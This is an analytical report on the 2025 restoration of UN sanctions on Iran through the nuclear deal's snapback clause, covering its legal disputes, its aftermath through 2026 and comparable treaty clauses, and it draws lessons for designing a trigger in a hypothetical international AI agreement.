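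The E3 also maintained that they had followed the required procedure. The European Union, as the deal's coordinator, had acknowledged their January 2020 referral the same day. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never met on the matter and that the later steps never took place. But the E3's notification lists a commission meeting on 26 February 2020 and three more that year, the last at ministerial level. An advisory board was optional, so the lack of one is weak evidence against the E3.

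The record does not show that the procedure ever ended. The extension of January 2020 had no end date, and Security Council Report writes that the E3 later suspended the process. One can read the procedure as still open in 2025, or as having run for more than five years when the text allowed 35 days. The second reading, which is the E3's, seems more sensible, because under the first an accused state that had agreed to an extension could block the snapback forever by never agreeing to end it.

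But the E3 were in an awkward position, because they had once used the exhaustion argument against Iran. When Iran began to cut back its commitments in 2019, it claimed the right to do so in response to the American withdrawal. The E3 rejected the claim, arguing that Iran hadn't exhausted the dispute procedure. Iran says that it had. In a letter to the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, which Iran (2025) circulated through the IAEA, Araghchi dated Iran's first referral to 10 May 2018, two days after the United States withdrew.

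| Referral | What followed | The other side's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, May 2018 | The commission met in May 2018 and its ministers in July | The E3 say that the participants never recognised it as a referral |
| E3, January 2020 | An open-ended extension, then four commission meetings in 2020 | Iran says that it, Russia and China rejected the referral, and that the E3 never exhausted the procedure |
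| Iran, July 2020 | The coordinator confirmed the referral | The E3 say that it came more than a year after Iran had stopped performing |

The E3 could argue that the two cases differ because a state must exhaust the procedure before suspending its own commitments, but not before notifying the Council. Paragraph 36 makes that difficult, since it offers both remedies at the end of the same procedure. Their stronger argument is that paragraph 11 is a binding Council decision and does not require a state to exhaust the procedure first. Even on that argument, the E3 were holding Iran to a requirement they did not think legally bound them.

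### The E3's own breaches

The remaining objection, which lawyers call the clean hands doctrine, is that a state can't enforce a bargain it has broken. Iran, Russia and China cited the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia, in which the judges wrote that a party that "disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" can't keep the rights it claims to derive from the relationship.

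Iran cites the trade and finance that never materialised after 2018 as evidence that the E3 breached the deal. It says that they went along with the American sanctions and did not meaningfully fulfil any of the eleven commitments they made after a ministerial meeting in July 2018. It also says that they kept restrictions in October 2023 that the deal's timetable required them to lift, and imposed new ones on Iranian airlines and shipping. In an earlier letter, sent in July 2025, Araghchi had concluded that the E3 had lost their status as participants. That goes well beyond the 2020 precedent, because the United States had announced its departure, whereas the E3 kept attending meetings.

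The E3 reply that they kept to the deal. They left sanctions lifted for years while Iran was breaking its limits, and they set up INSTEX, a channel meant to let European companies trade with Iran despite American sanctions. Iran calls INSTEX symbolic and says it never handled meaningful sums. The European governments say they kept the restrictions in 2023 in response to Iran's non-compliance. Iran says it reduced its own compliance in response to the American withdrawal and European inaction, so each side justifies its conduct by pointing to what the other did first.

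The legal principle is also less secure than the quotation from the Namibia opinion makes it look. The International Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims at the preliminary stage on the ground that the claimant had unclean hands. Sedehi cites its decisions in *Jadhav* and *Certain Iranian Assets*. The Court has left open whether the argument could succeed on the substance of a case, but it has generally been cautious and hasn't accepted it. Sedehi suggests the three governments would do better to rely on the broader principles of reciprocity and good faith.

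The E3 may also have had no legal obligations to break. If the JCPOA is only a political arrangement, as Craft maintained, failing to carry it out doesn't forfeit a legal right. Sedehi disagrees, writing that the Court looks to what the parties intended, not the document's form, and that the participants committed in the preamble to implementing the deal in good faith.

Accepting the principle would also cause trouble for Iran, because it too was claiming a benefit under Resolution 2231, the permanent end of the old sanctions on 18 October 2025. Craft made a similar complaint in 2020, saying that Iran still enjoyed the resolution's benefits while violating its arms restrictions. Iran can answer only by showing that its own breaches were justified and the E3's were not. That depends on the order of events since 2018, and no tribunal had the job of judging the dispute.

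The Council proceeded despite all three objections. Russia raised its challenge as a point of order before the vote of 19 September 2025, and said afterwards that taking part did not mean it recognised the notification. But South Korea, as president, had already introduced the kind of draft that Indonesia and Niger had declined to introduce in 2020, and a majority then voted as if the notification were valid. China, Iran and Russia repeated their position in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025). The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript shows that Britain was still defending the trigger against Russia and China at a Council meeting in 2026.

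### Drafting a trigger that is harder to dispute

Resolution 2231 covers in detail what happens after a notification, but has very little on whether a notification is valid. A reversed snapback would be open to the same disputes over validity, but it is still only a design, so its designers could still write rules for handling them.

The drafters of an AI agreement would have to specify who counts as a party after leaving. One sentence in paragraph 11 could have prevented the 2020 dispute by stating whether a state lost its power to trigger snapback on the day it withdrew. In an AI agreement, the concern would be withdrawal by incumbents. The clause would have little effect if an incumbent could escape the restrictions by leaving shortly before its access promise fell due, so the text would need to keep a departing incumbent bound for any deadline already set.

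The rule on parties in breach is harder to write. If any breach cancels the right to trigger snapback, the accused state will nearly always have a defence, because after several years of a failing agreement each side can point to something the other didn't do. But if breaches are ignored, a state can wreck an agreement and then punish its partner for the consequences, which is roughly how many saw the American attempt in 2020. A compromise would be to disqualify a state only if an agreed body had found it in serious breach before it gave notice. Incumbents could still complain that a claimant state had secretly trained too large a model, but they couldn't raise the complaint for the first time after missing their own deadline.

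Somebody also has to certify that the earlier steps are complete. The European Union, as coordinator, could acknowledge a referral but had no power to declare the procedure finished. Iran also didn't regard it as neutral, partly because Kallas had called for an end to the Iranian nuclear programme. A clause can avoid the need for a trusted certifier by treating the earlier steps as complete after a fixed number of days and requiring every extension to have a new end date.

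The approaching expiry of the snapback mechanism on 18 October shaped what both sides did in 2025. Davenport thought the Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran once the E3 lost the mechanism, so Iran gained from every week that passed without a notification. But Davenport also warned that pressure works best alongside a credible diplomatic way out, which was hard to see in August 2025. The United States had faced a similar deadline in 2020, when the arms embargo was about to expire rather than the snapback mechanism. It gave notice 59 days before its 18 October deadline, and the E3 gave notice 51 days before theirs.

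The resolution's approaching expiry explains the timing of the E3's notification better than their later decisions. After Russia and China removed the bar on Council discussion from their draft, it would have extended the resolution, and the power to trigger snapback, until April 2026. The E3 and their allies rejected it because Iran would have given nothing in return. By then they evidently preferred restored sanctions to more time on those terms.

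A fixed expiry date would be especially awkward for a reversed snapback. Incumbents running late would have a reason to stall until the date passed, while claimant states would have to trigger the restrictions before then, even against an incumbent close to delivering. The trigger could instead lapse when the promised access arrives, however long that takes. Incumbents could then end the threat only by providing the access.

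## What the restored sanctions changed after September 2025

The snapback process was completed on 27 September 2025, but that didn't ensure that governments would apply the sanctions or that Iran would open its nuclear sites. Most Security Council members treat the sanctions as binding law, but the UN committee that supervises them did not meet in the following year. Inspectors know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the summer of 2025, although two wars caused much of that loss.

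### Two views of the law

France, the United Kingdom, the United States and most other Council members hold that the six old resolutions bind every UN member again. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that, on their reading, only the paragraphs of Resolution 2231 that suspended the sanctions have ended. Western and Gulf governments repeated in June 2026 that the six resolutions are binding under the UN Charter, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*.

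The UN Secretariat also considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, and the committee's website and sanctions list are back in place, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Secretariat had taken no side in 2020. Russia's representative called its new position "erroneous and unlawful".

Russia and China maintain that nobody validly triggered the snapback and that Resolution 2231 therefore expired in full on 18 October 2025. In their view, its expiry permanently ended the sanctions and the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear program. According to Iran International, they wrote in a joint letter with Iran that the IAEA's duty to report under the resolution had also ended.

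The Council's vote and the Secretariat's practice support the majority's position, but no court has ruled on the question, and a government that agrees with Russia and China can carry on as before. *Snapback*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI whose writer had favoured triggering the clause, says there seems to be no earlier case of permanent members refusing outright to accept the outcome of a Council vote.

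If the majority is right, the sanctions now have no expiry date. Lifting them again would take a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto.

### A committee that one member can stop

The 1737 Committee, named after the Security Council resolution that created it in 2006, supervises the sanctions. All fifteen Council members sit on it. It maintains the sanctions list, considers requests for exemptions and must report to the Council every 90 days.

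The committee works by consensus. The acting chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes if no member objects in time. The other fourteen members can't outvote a single objector. Russia and China could also have blocked individual decisions before 2015, but they accepted then that the committee existed.

In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council presidency and was acting as the committee's chair, circulated a draft report on the committee's first months. China and Russia objected. The committee had held no meetings, according to Security Council Report, so the draft had little to cover. The committee had received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and allowed all nine. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but evidently nobody counted those letters as objections. The two governments had little reason to block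 requests that loosened the sanctions.

The committee had no chair of its own because Council members choose the heads of all their committees and working groups as one package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the 1737 Committee, and the three Western permanent members would not accept one without it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the Council had by then gone longer without appointing chairs than in any year since it began recording them this way in 1979. The delay began with an unrelated American objection to Colombia heading the Haiti committee, but Colombia dropped its bid in December 2025.

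Colombia later proposed a workaround in which members would agree orally on a chair for the 1737 Committee on Iran, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would then publish a list of all the other chairs. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had opposed treating this committee separately, so accepting the plan was a concession. Russia and China were apparently uncomfortable with the plan because it required the committee to meet.

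Because no committee had a chair, each month's Council president handled the committees' urgent business, so the work depended partly on who held the presidency. China chose not to circulate the Iran committee's report during its presidency in May, and Colombia circulated it in June. The deadlock also affected sanctions on other countries, because those committees couldn't receive briefings from their own experts between published reports.

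In June, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime. Arab News reports that by 10 September the committee had been blocked for a fourth consecutive quarter and had not met since its return.

### The expert panel and the votes of 2026

A panel of experts is supposed to investigate and report breaches of the sanctions. Unlike the sanctions committee, the panel has a fixed-term mandate, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The restored mandate was due to run out on 27 September 2026. In April the Secretariat proposed eight members, but China and Russia rejected them, according to The National, so the panel never started work.

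The United States nevertheless drafted a resolution to extend the mandate for a year. Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council split exactly the same way on whether to hold meetings about Iran.

| Date in 2026 | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Hold a meeting on Iran? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
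| June | Hold a meeting on Iran? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 17 September | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 October | Hold a meeting on Iran? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |

The veto does not apply to procedural questions such as the agenda, so nine votes are enough to hold a meeting even if a permanent member objects. Renewing a mandate is a substantive decision, which any permanent member can block. Anews reports that the October meeting began with the same vote on the agenda, more than a year after the sanctions had supposedly returned.

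Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. But choosing a chair, appointing experts and renewing their mandate still required agreement under the ordinary rules, which let the two countries block the UN bodies that would have monitored the sanctions. A reversed snapback would have the same weakness if its monitors needed the incumbents' approval.

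The September veto had limited practical effect because the panel whose mandate it ended had no members. Britain's ambassador told the Council that the sanctions remained "fully in force". The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the Council was losing its principal source of impartial, evidence-based reporting on violations. The Council had already lacked that reporting for a year, since the panel had never issued a report.

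In September 2025, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organisation, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate the UN monitoring panel. They did not recreate it, so the snapback failed by that test. But the test measures only UN monitoring, and governments can enforce sanctions without it.

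The Western powers may now monitor the sanctions outside the Council. After Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea in March 2024, a group of states set up its own monitoring team. A similar team for Iran could include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (AP, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a body could collect and publish evidence, but Russia and China could easily dismiss its findings if its members were mainly Iran's accusers.

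### How governments applied the sanctions

UN sanctions require each state to enforce them through its own laws, ports and banks, even without a working committee. Any country may seize and dispose of banned goods, for example, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *United Nations Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran* notes. But without a committee or a panel, a state that ignores the sanctions is less likely to face a UN report about it.

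The European Union brought back some of its own sanctions along with the UN measures, according to RUSI. The change for European companies was probably smaller than it sounds, because the E3 had kept some of their earlier restrictions and many firms had avoided Iran since 2018 for fear of American penalties.

The nine exemption requests are modest evidence that some states applied the asset freeze, since an exemption is needed only where a government enforces the freeze. The requests don't show how many governments took part or how strictly they enforced the rest of the sanctions.

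The United States accuses Russia of openly breaking the restored arms restrictions. According to an American statement in an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of Resolution 1929, and has repeatedly acquired close-range ballistic missiles from Iran, in breach of Resolution 1747. The statement does not date the missile deliveries, so some may have come before the snapback.

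Britain also accuses Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. These charges come from governments with a strong interest in making them, and the panel that could have checked them never operated. The charges are at least consistent with Russia's stated position that it has no sanctions to obey.

China's oil trade with Iran is much better documented, but it isn't a good test of compliance, because none of the six restored resolutions bans buying Iranian oil. The sanctions that threaten Chinese buyers are American. Chinese refiners had been buying more than 1.5 million barrels a day for at least a year, according to The Soufan Center (2025), an American security research group. The Chinese government said before the sanctions returned that the purchases would continue.

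The snapback could still have reduced Iran's oil income by making buyers more cautious. In October 2025, experts cited by the Soufan Center expected Iran to increase its discount to 20 per cent. If Iran exported 1.5 million barrels a day at a pre-discount price of 60 dollars a barrel, each extra percentage point of discount would cost it about 900,000 dollars a day. Later trade would be hard to interpret even with good figures, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf.

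### Effects on Iran's economy

Iran's currency fell to a record low of 1.42 million rials to the dollar in late December 2025, according to *Iran Summary December 2025* (2026), a digest from the American advocacy institute JINSA. Protests broke out in Tehran on 28 December and spread across the country. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) attributes the protests to high inflation, rising food prices and the currency's collapse.

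Iran's currency reached its low three months after the sanctions returned, but the timing alone does not show that the snapback did serious damage. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June, and American sanctions had been restricting its trade since 2018. RUSI's commentary argues that most of the economic pressure comes from the American sanctions. It expected the UN measures to have a limited but not negligible additional effect, because companies and banks around the world were already avoiding Iran. That seems the most reasonable estimate, though it is a judgement from the first days after the snapback rather than a measurement.

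The United States has also continued to impose its own sanctions. On 23 November 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators that it accuses of moving money for Iran, according to *Sanctions Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The Treasury had identified about 14.7 billion dollars of financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that may be linked to this network. Because that total includes the eight months before the UN sanctions returned, it doesn't show whether such activity rose or fell afterwards. It does suggest that Iran could still move large sums despite the US and UN sanctions.

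### Inspections and the missing uranium

Iran had blocked inspections before the E3 triggered the snapback. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation. The Cairo agreement of September was supposed to bring the inspectors back. When the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend cooperation again, though the details were unclear (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

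Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, almost eight weeks after the snapback, according to the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. The IAEA's board adopted a resolution the same day that called for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The resolution therefore looks like the immediate cause, although the return of the sanctions had already removed much of what Iran hoped to gain from the agreement.

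The war that began in February 2026 made inspections harder still. It damaged more nuclear facilities, and the IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has cited security concerns as a reason for refusing access, but Locetta answered that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the four Western powers told the IAEA board in November that no technical obstacle remained.

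In the quarter before that meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has cooperated there to some extent and arranged for the agency to deliver equipment for checking spent fuel. But it has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. It has also not let them see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

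The largest gap in the IAEA's knowledge is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency estimated that just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. France's ambassador said in September 2026 that this much uranium would be enough for about ten nuclear devices.

Some of the material could be under rubble, and Iran could have moved some of it, but outsiders have no verified account of it. The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. As Tabnak points out, this doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any of it to weapons.

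On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. China, Niger and Russia voted against. It was the board's first referral of Iran in 20 years, and the earlier one had led to the original UN sanctions. The new referral put Iran's non-compliance formally before the Council but did not make it easier for the Council to act, because Russia and China can be expected to veto any new sanctions this time.

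### Separating the snapback from the wars

No one can know what Iran would have done if the E3 had let the clause expire. The strikes of June 2025 came before the E3 triggered the snapback, and the war of 2026 began five months after the sanctions returned. Either alone could explain Iran's refusal to admit inspectors.

Comparing Iran's actions with the E3's conditions avoids part of this difficulty. Fourteen months after the sanctions returned, Iran had not restored inspectors' access or accounted for its enriched uranium. It did negotiate with the United States, as the E3 had also asked, and talks were under way when the American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026.

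In June the two governments signed a memorandum that paused the fighting and left the nuclear questions for a final deal. It expired on 17 August before they reached one. The wish to end the war is enough to explain those later talks, so they are weak evidence that the sanctions worked.

The threat of sanctions may have influenced Iran more than their return did. Iran made its offers on Bushehr and in Cairo before the sanctions came back, and it has offered the inspectors nothing as broad since. Once the E3 used the snapback, they could no longer offer to withhold it in exchange for cooperation. This order of events is only suggestive, because the board's November resolution and the war also gave Iran reasons to refuse.

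The E3 did keep something to bargain with, because the Council would have had no nuclear sanctions on Iran left to lift if they had let the clause expire. In June 2026, Security Council Report considered a settlement between Iran and the United States the most effective way out, with limits on the nuclear programme in return for lifting the UN sanctions again. At the start of December, Steptoe's lawyers thought the two governments' aims were still too far apart to make even an end to the fighting likely.

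## Other automatic clauses, and which side they bind

Peace settlements, trade deals, environmental treaties and the law of the sea include clauses that attach consequences to missed dates and broken promises. Some, like the snapback on Iran, restrict the weaker side. Others respond to a failure by the stronger side, usually by freeing the weaker side from a duty or removing one of the stronger side's legal protections. Few existing clauses put a new restriction on the stronger side, as a reversed snapback would, and those that do depend on conditions that an AI agreement may not meet.

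### Yugoslavia's signature in 1995

The Security Council wrote a snapback twenty years before the Iranian one. On 21 November 1995, the governments involved in the Bosnian war initialled a peace agreement in Dayton, Ohio, but they still had to sign it formally. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1022, *Former Yugoslavia, U.N. Doc. S/RES/1022 (1995)*, which immediately suspended the sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro.

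Under paragraph 1, the sanctions would return from the fifth day after the UN Secretary-General reported that Yugoslavia had missed the date for signing and that the other parties were ready to sign. The second condition protected Yugoslavia from punishment for a delay that someone else had caused. An AI agreement would need a similar condition, because an incumbent could hardly deliver chips on time to a claimant state that hadn't finished the building meant to house them.

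Paragraph 3 added a broader trigger for the period after signature. Either the High Representative, who oversaw the civilian side of the settlement, or the commander of the international force could inform the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations. The suspension would then end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, "unless the Council decides otherwise". Any permanent member could veto such a decision, so the Council had used a reverse veto long before the Iranian deal.

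The main difference is that the Yugoslav clause took effect only if an official with a mandate to supervise the settlement reported a failure, so no government could trigger it simply by stating what it believed. The commander had to report "through the appropriate political authorities", which still gave governments some control over him. But nobody could have argued, as the Council did in 2020, about whether the accuser had the right to accuse.

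Yugoslavia signed in Paris on 14 December 1995, and the sanctions never returned. In mid-1996 Western officials threatened to restore them to force out Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader whom a UN tribunal had indicted for genocide, and he gave up his offices that July. The Council ended the sanctions permanently in October 1996, after Bosnia's first post-war elections. Paragraph 4 had tied their end to those elections and to the withdrawal of Bosnian Serb forces rather than to a date, so Yugoslavia couldn't escape the threat by stalling.

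This record is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Yugoslavia badly wanted the sanctions lifted, and a signature is one of the easiest promises to verify. Access to AI models or computing power would arrive over months or years, and the two sides could disagree about whether it was good enough.

The resolution treated the Bosnian Serbs more strictly than Yugoslavia. Sanctions on them remained until the day after the force commander confirmed that their troops had withdrawn behind the agreed lines. Claimant states could likewise ask incumbents to act first, and accept limits on AI only once the promised access had arrived. They would then need no snapback. Incumbents would probably object that the claimant states could take the access and keep building.

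### Cars in the US-Korea trade agreement

The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, in force since March 2012, removed the two countries' tariffs on each other's cars in stages. If one country broke the agreement in a way that harmed the other's car trade, Annex 22-A let the other restore its tariffs. The annex is in the agreement's chapter on disputes, *Institutional Provisions and Dispute Settlement*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative.

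A complaint went first to a joint committee of officials, which had 30 days to settle it. If the committee failed, the complainant could ask for a panel. Within a week, the two governments drew three names by lot from an agreed list: one American, one Korean, and a chair from a third country. The panel had 120 days to produce an initial report and another 21 to finish it. It had to decide whether there was a breach and whether it had "materially affected" the complainant's car trade. If the panel found both, the complainant could raise its tariff on passenger cars as high as the ordinary rate it charged most of its trading partners.

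These periods add up to 178 days. The agreement's ordinary procedure took at least about 450 days from complaint to retaliation, plus the time needed to choose a panel. Unlike the car procedure, it also let the losing country avoid retaliation by paying an annual sum. If the two sides couldn't agree on the amount, it would be half the value of the trade benefits at stake.

*Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)* (Grimmett, 2011) describes the car remedy as an "automatic right" to raise tariffs. The right was automatic because the country that won the dispute needed no further permission. But that country still had to decide to raise the tariffs, whereas the sanctions on Iran returned by themselves. The accused country had a hearing first, and the winner had to lower the tariffs again once the breach ended.

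The annex gave both countries the same rights, but the threat was greater for Korea because it sold far more cars in the United States than it bought from there. This was true even though Korea's ordinary car tariff was 8 per cent and the American one only 2.5 per cent. A clause in an AI agreement could have the same defect. If it allowed any party to suspend chip exports to a party in breach, only the few states that export chips could use it.

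No panel appears to have ruled under the annex. It was due to end after ten years unless a panel had found a breach, so it would have lapsed in March 2022. It may still have had an effect. Grimmett points out that states rarely use the panels in American trade agreements, and that the possibility of a panel can encourage an early settlement.

### Investment promises in 2025

Japan and Korea accepted a much less balanced arrangement in 2025. Each promised to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs than President Trump had threatened. Japan pledged 550 billion dollars. Korea pledged 350 billion, including 150 billion for shipbuilding, and the United States set a general tariff of 15 per cent on Korean goods, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025).

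The Japanese terms are in a memorandum of 4 September 2025, which the Government of Japan has published. The US president selects the projects, and Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. Japan may decline to fund a project after consulting the United States. If it doesn't pay in full by the requested date, it loses the interest part of its returns until the United States has collected an extra amount equal to the unpaid sum.

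If Japan "elects not to fund" a project, the United States "may also impose" tariffs at a rate the president decides. The Japan Times calls this a "boomerang" clause. The memorandum states that the United States doesn't intend to raise tariffs while Japan is faithfully implementing it and has not failed to fund any investment. On that wording, Japan would lose at least this assurance if it paid late.

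Under the memorandum, only the loss of interest is automatic when investment fails to arrive. The president may also choose to raise tariffs, with no independent finding required, no upper limit and no rule for when the tariffs must come down. An executive order from the same day tells the US commerce secretary to monitor Japan's progress and allows the United States to consider higher tariffs if Japan fails to carry out its commitments (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the order as a source of persistent leverage over Japan.

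Korea's memorandum is similar. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), Korea may decline a project, but it then faces a tariff response, and the US president decides its scope. Korea did obtain a $20 billion annual cap on the funds it must provide. The institute is a registered agent of a Korean public corporation, so it isn't neutral, but its account matches the Japanese text.

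On 26 January 2026, before Korea had declined anything, Trump threatened 25 per cent tariffs because the Korean legislature had not passed the law needed to fund the investments. The legislature passed it 45 days after the threat, as the institute reports in *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026). The order of events suggests that the threat helped, though the government already supported the deal and had a majority.

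Korea has remained under pressure even while carrying out its side of the bargain. By October 2026 it had paid a first 2.4 billion dollars towards a gas-fired power plant in Texas, meant to supply AI data centres, but Trump was threatening to double tariffs unless it joined a gas project in Alaska. The United States had also imposed a 12.5 per cent tariff over goods made with forced labour, though cars, semiconductors and steel were exempt, according to The Korea Times' *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (2026). Korean officials feared that another investigation would push the total tariff above the agreed 15 per cent.

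Korea has little recourse if that happens, because the memorandum isn't legally binding. The American duties in it are also weaker than the Korean ones. The United States is to "endeavor" to find buyers for what the projects produce and to choose Korean suppliers where feasible. When Korea asked for contractual guarantees on both points for the Texas plant, the United States reportedly refused (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Inside the Korea-U.S. $200 billion investment package tug-of-war*). Japan's memorandum lets either side end it at any time. Japan could do so if the United States disappointed it, but would then also lose the assurance on tariffs.

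These deals come closest to what a claimant state should fear, because both sides made promises but only the weaker side's promise has a deadline and a penalty.

### Missing aid under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contains a bargain much like the AI one. Developing countries agreed to give up useful technology, and in return richer countries agreed to pay the extra costs and transfer substitutes. Under the protocol, though, the richer countries had to restrict themselves first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their own cuts by ten years.

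The richer countries were slow to pay. They had pledged 393 million dollars to the treaty's fund for 1991 to 1994, but by October 1994 the fund had received only 216 million and spent only 25 million. India threatened to leave unless they honoured their commitments. Duval (1999), who gives these figures in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that the United States denied any legal obligation to contribute, though she thinks the treaty's wording creates one.

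Three paragraphs of *Article 5*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the treaty text, deal with this problem. Paragraph 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised money and technology. Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it can't comply because the help is inadequate. The parties must consider the notification at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". In the meantime, paragraph 7 bars anyone from starting the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country.

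Duval considers this the best option for developing countries, since it lets them stay in the treaty, avoid penalties and force a discussion of the missing aid. But the protection ends at the meeting unless the parties agree to extend it, and the country then faces the ordinary procedure again. The country must still cut its use of the chemicals throughout. The three paragraphs place no restrictions on countries that haven't paid.

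The voting rule makes agreement harder. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The richer countries can therefore block both action against themselves and an extension of the protection, so the default favours them. A claimant state should want the opposite, a release that continues until a meeting votes to end it.

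No developing country appears to have used paragraph 6 formally. Duval discusses several other ways to put pressure on countries that don't pay, but each has a weakness:

- A country can withdraw, but only after four years in the treaty and a further year's notice. Other parties must then restrict trade with it in the controlled chemicals and in goods that contain them.
- Developing countries can vote together to block faster phase-outs. This gives them a real bargaining position, but it only prevents new restrictions on themselves.
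- They can publicly name the countries that haven't paid. Duval cites commentators who consider this effective because governments care about their reputations.
- Under the general law of treaties, a country can suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, but not towards all the other parties.

The last of these would be especially unhelpful for AI, because a country can't exceed a limit on training AI models towards only one incumbent, just as it can't emit ozone-depleting gases towards only one defaulting state. Claimant states would need an express right to suspend such a limit altogether.

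Payments improved after 1994. Duval puts the share of contributions paid for 1991 to 1995 at around 88 per cent. India's threat may have helped, but so may simpler causes, since the delays were partly administrative. The threat was credible because the richer countries needed India and China, which could have undone the cuts made elsewhere if they had kept expanding their use of the chemicals. In 1996 China's planners were aiming for 30 per cent more refrigerators that used the chemicals, while its government said replacing them would cost 260 million dollars. Few claimant states could threaten incumbents with anything comparable, at least in the first years of an AI agreement.

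### Iran's right to stop performing

The nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA) also gave the weaker side a remedy. In paragraph 26, the United States agreed not to reintroduce the sanctions it was lifting, and Iran said it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 gave any participant the same remedy at the end of the dispute process.

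These release clauses set no deadline and provide no independent judge, so Iran set its own deadlines. In May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, it stopped observing two limits on its stocks of nuclear material and gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. When they didn't, it exceeded another limit, and it kept doing so about every 60 days until January 2020. By then it no longer accepted any operational limits on enrichment.

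Iran's parliament went further in December 2020 and put a deadline into law. The government had to start enriching uranium to 20 per cent and, unless sanctions relief arrived within about two months, end the additional inspections Iran had accepted under the deal. The relief didn't arrive, and Iran ended those inspections in February 2021. Of the clauses discussed here, this comes closest to automatically releasing a party that didn't receive what it was promised, but Iran wrote it alone and the other participants never accepted it.

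Release let Iran make its nuclear programme much more advanced, but it didn't restore the lost trade. The United States did return to indirect talks in April 2021, though Joe Biden had promised to do so in his election campaign. The E3 also cited the steps Iran took as breaches when they restored the UN sanctions in 2025. A claimant state would run the same risk if an AI agreement contained both a release clause and penalties for exceeding the limits, so the text would have to state that a lawful release is not a breach.

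In the talks of 2021 and 2022, Iran sought a stronger guarantee, that no later US president would abandon the deal again. The Biden administration replied that it couldn't legally bind its successors, and a formal treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In February 2022, about 250 members of Iran's parliament called for guarantees that the Western powers would neither leave the deal nor use the snapback. Iran's foreign minister was still asking for stronger guarantees at the end of August, and the talks failed soon afterwards.

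The negotiators also discussed protections that didn't depend on an American promise. One reported idea was for Iran to store its advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so it could resume enrichment quickly if the United States left again. This would have made Iran's release from its commitments faster and more threatening, but it wouldn't have restricted the United States. Even when Iran bargained specifically for protection against a broken promise, it could hope for little more than a better form of release.

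Claimant states could copy the idea by keeping their chips and engineers while they observed the limits. Incumbents would then worry more about the claimants' release from those limits, but would also find their restraint less reassuring while the agreement was working.

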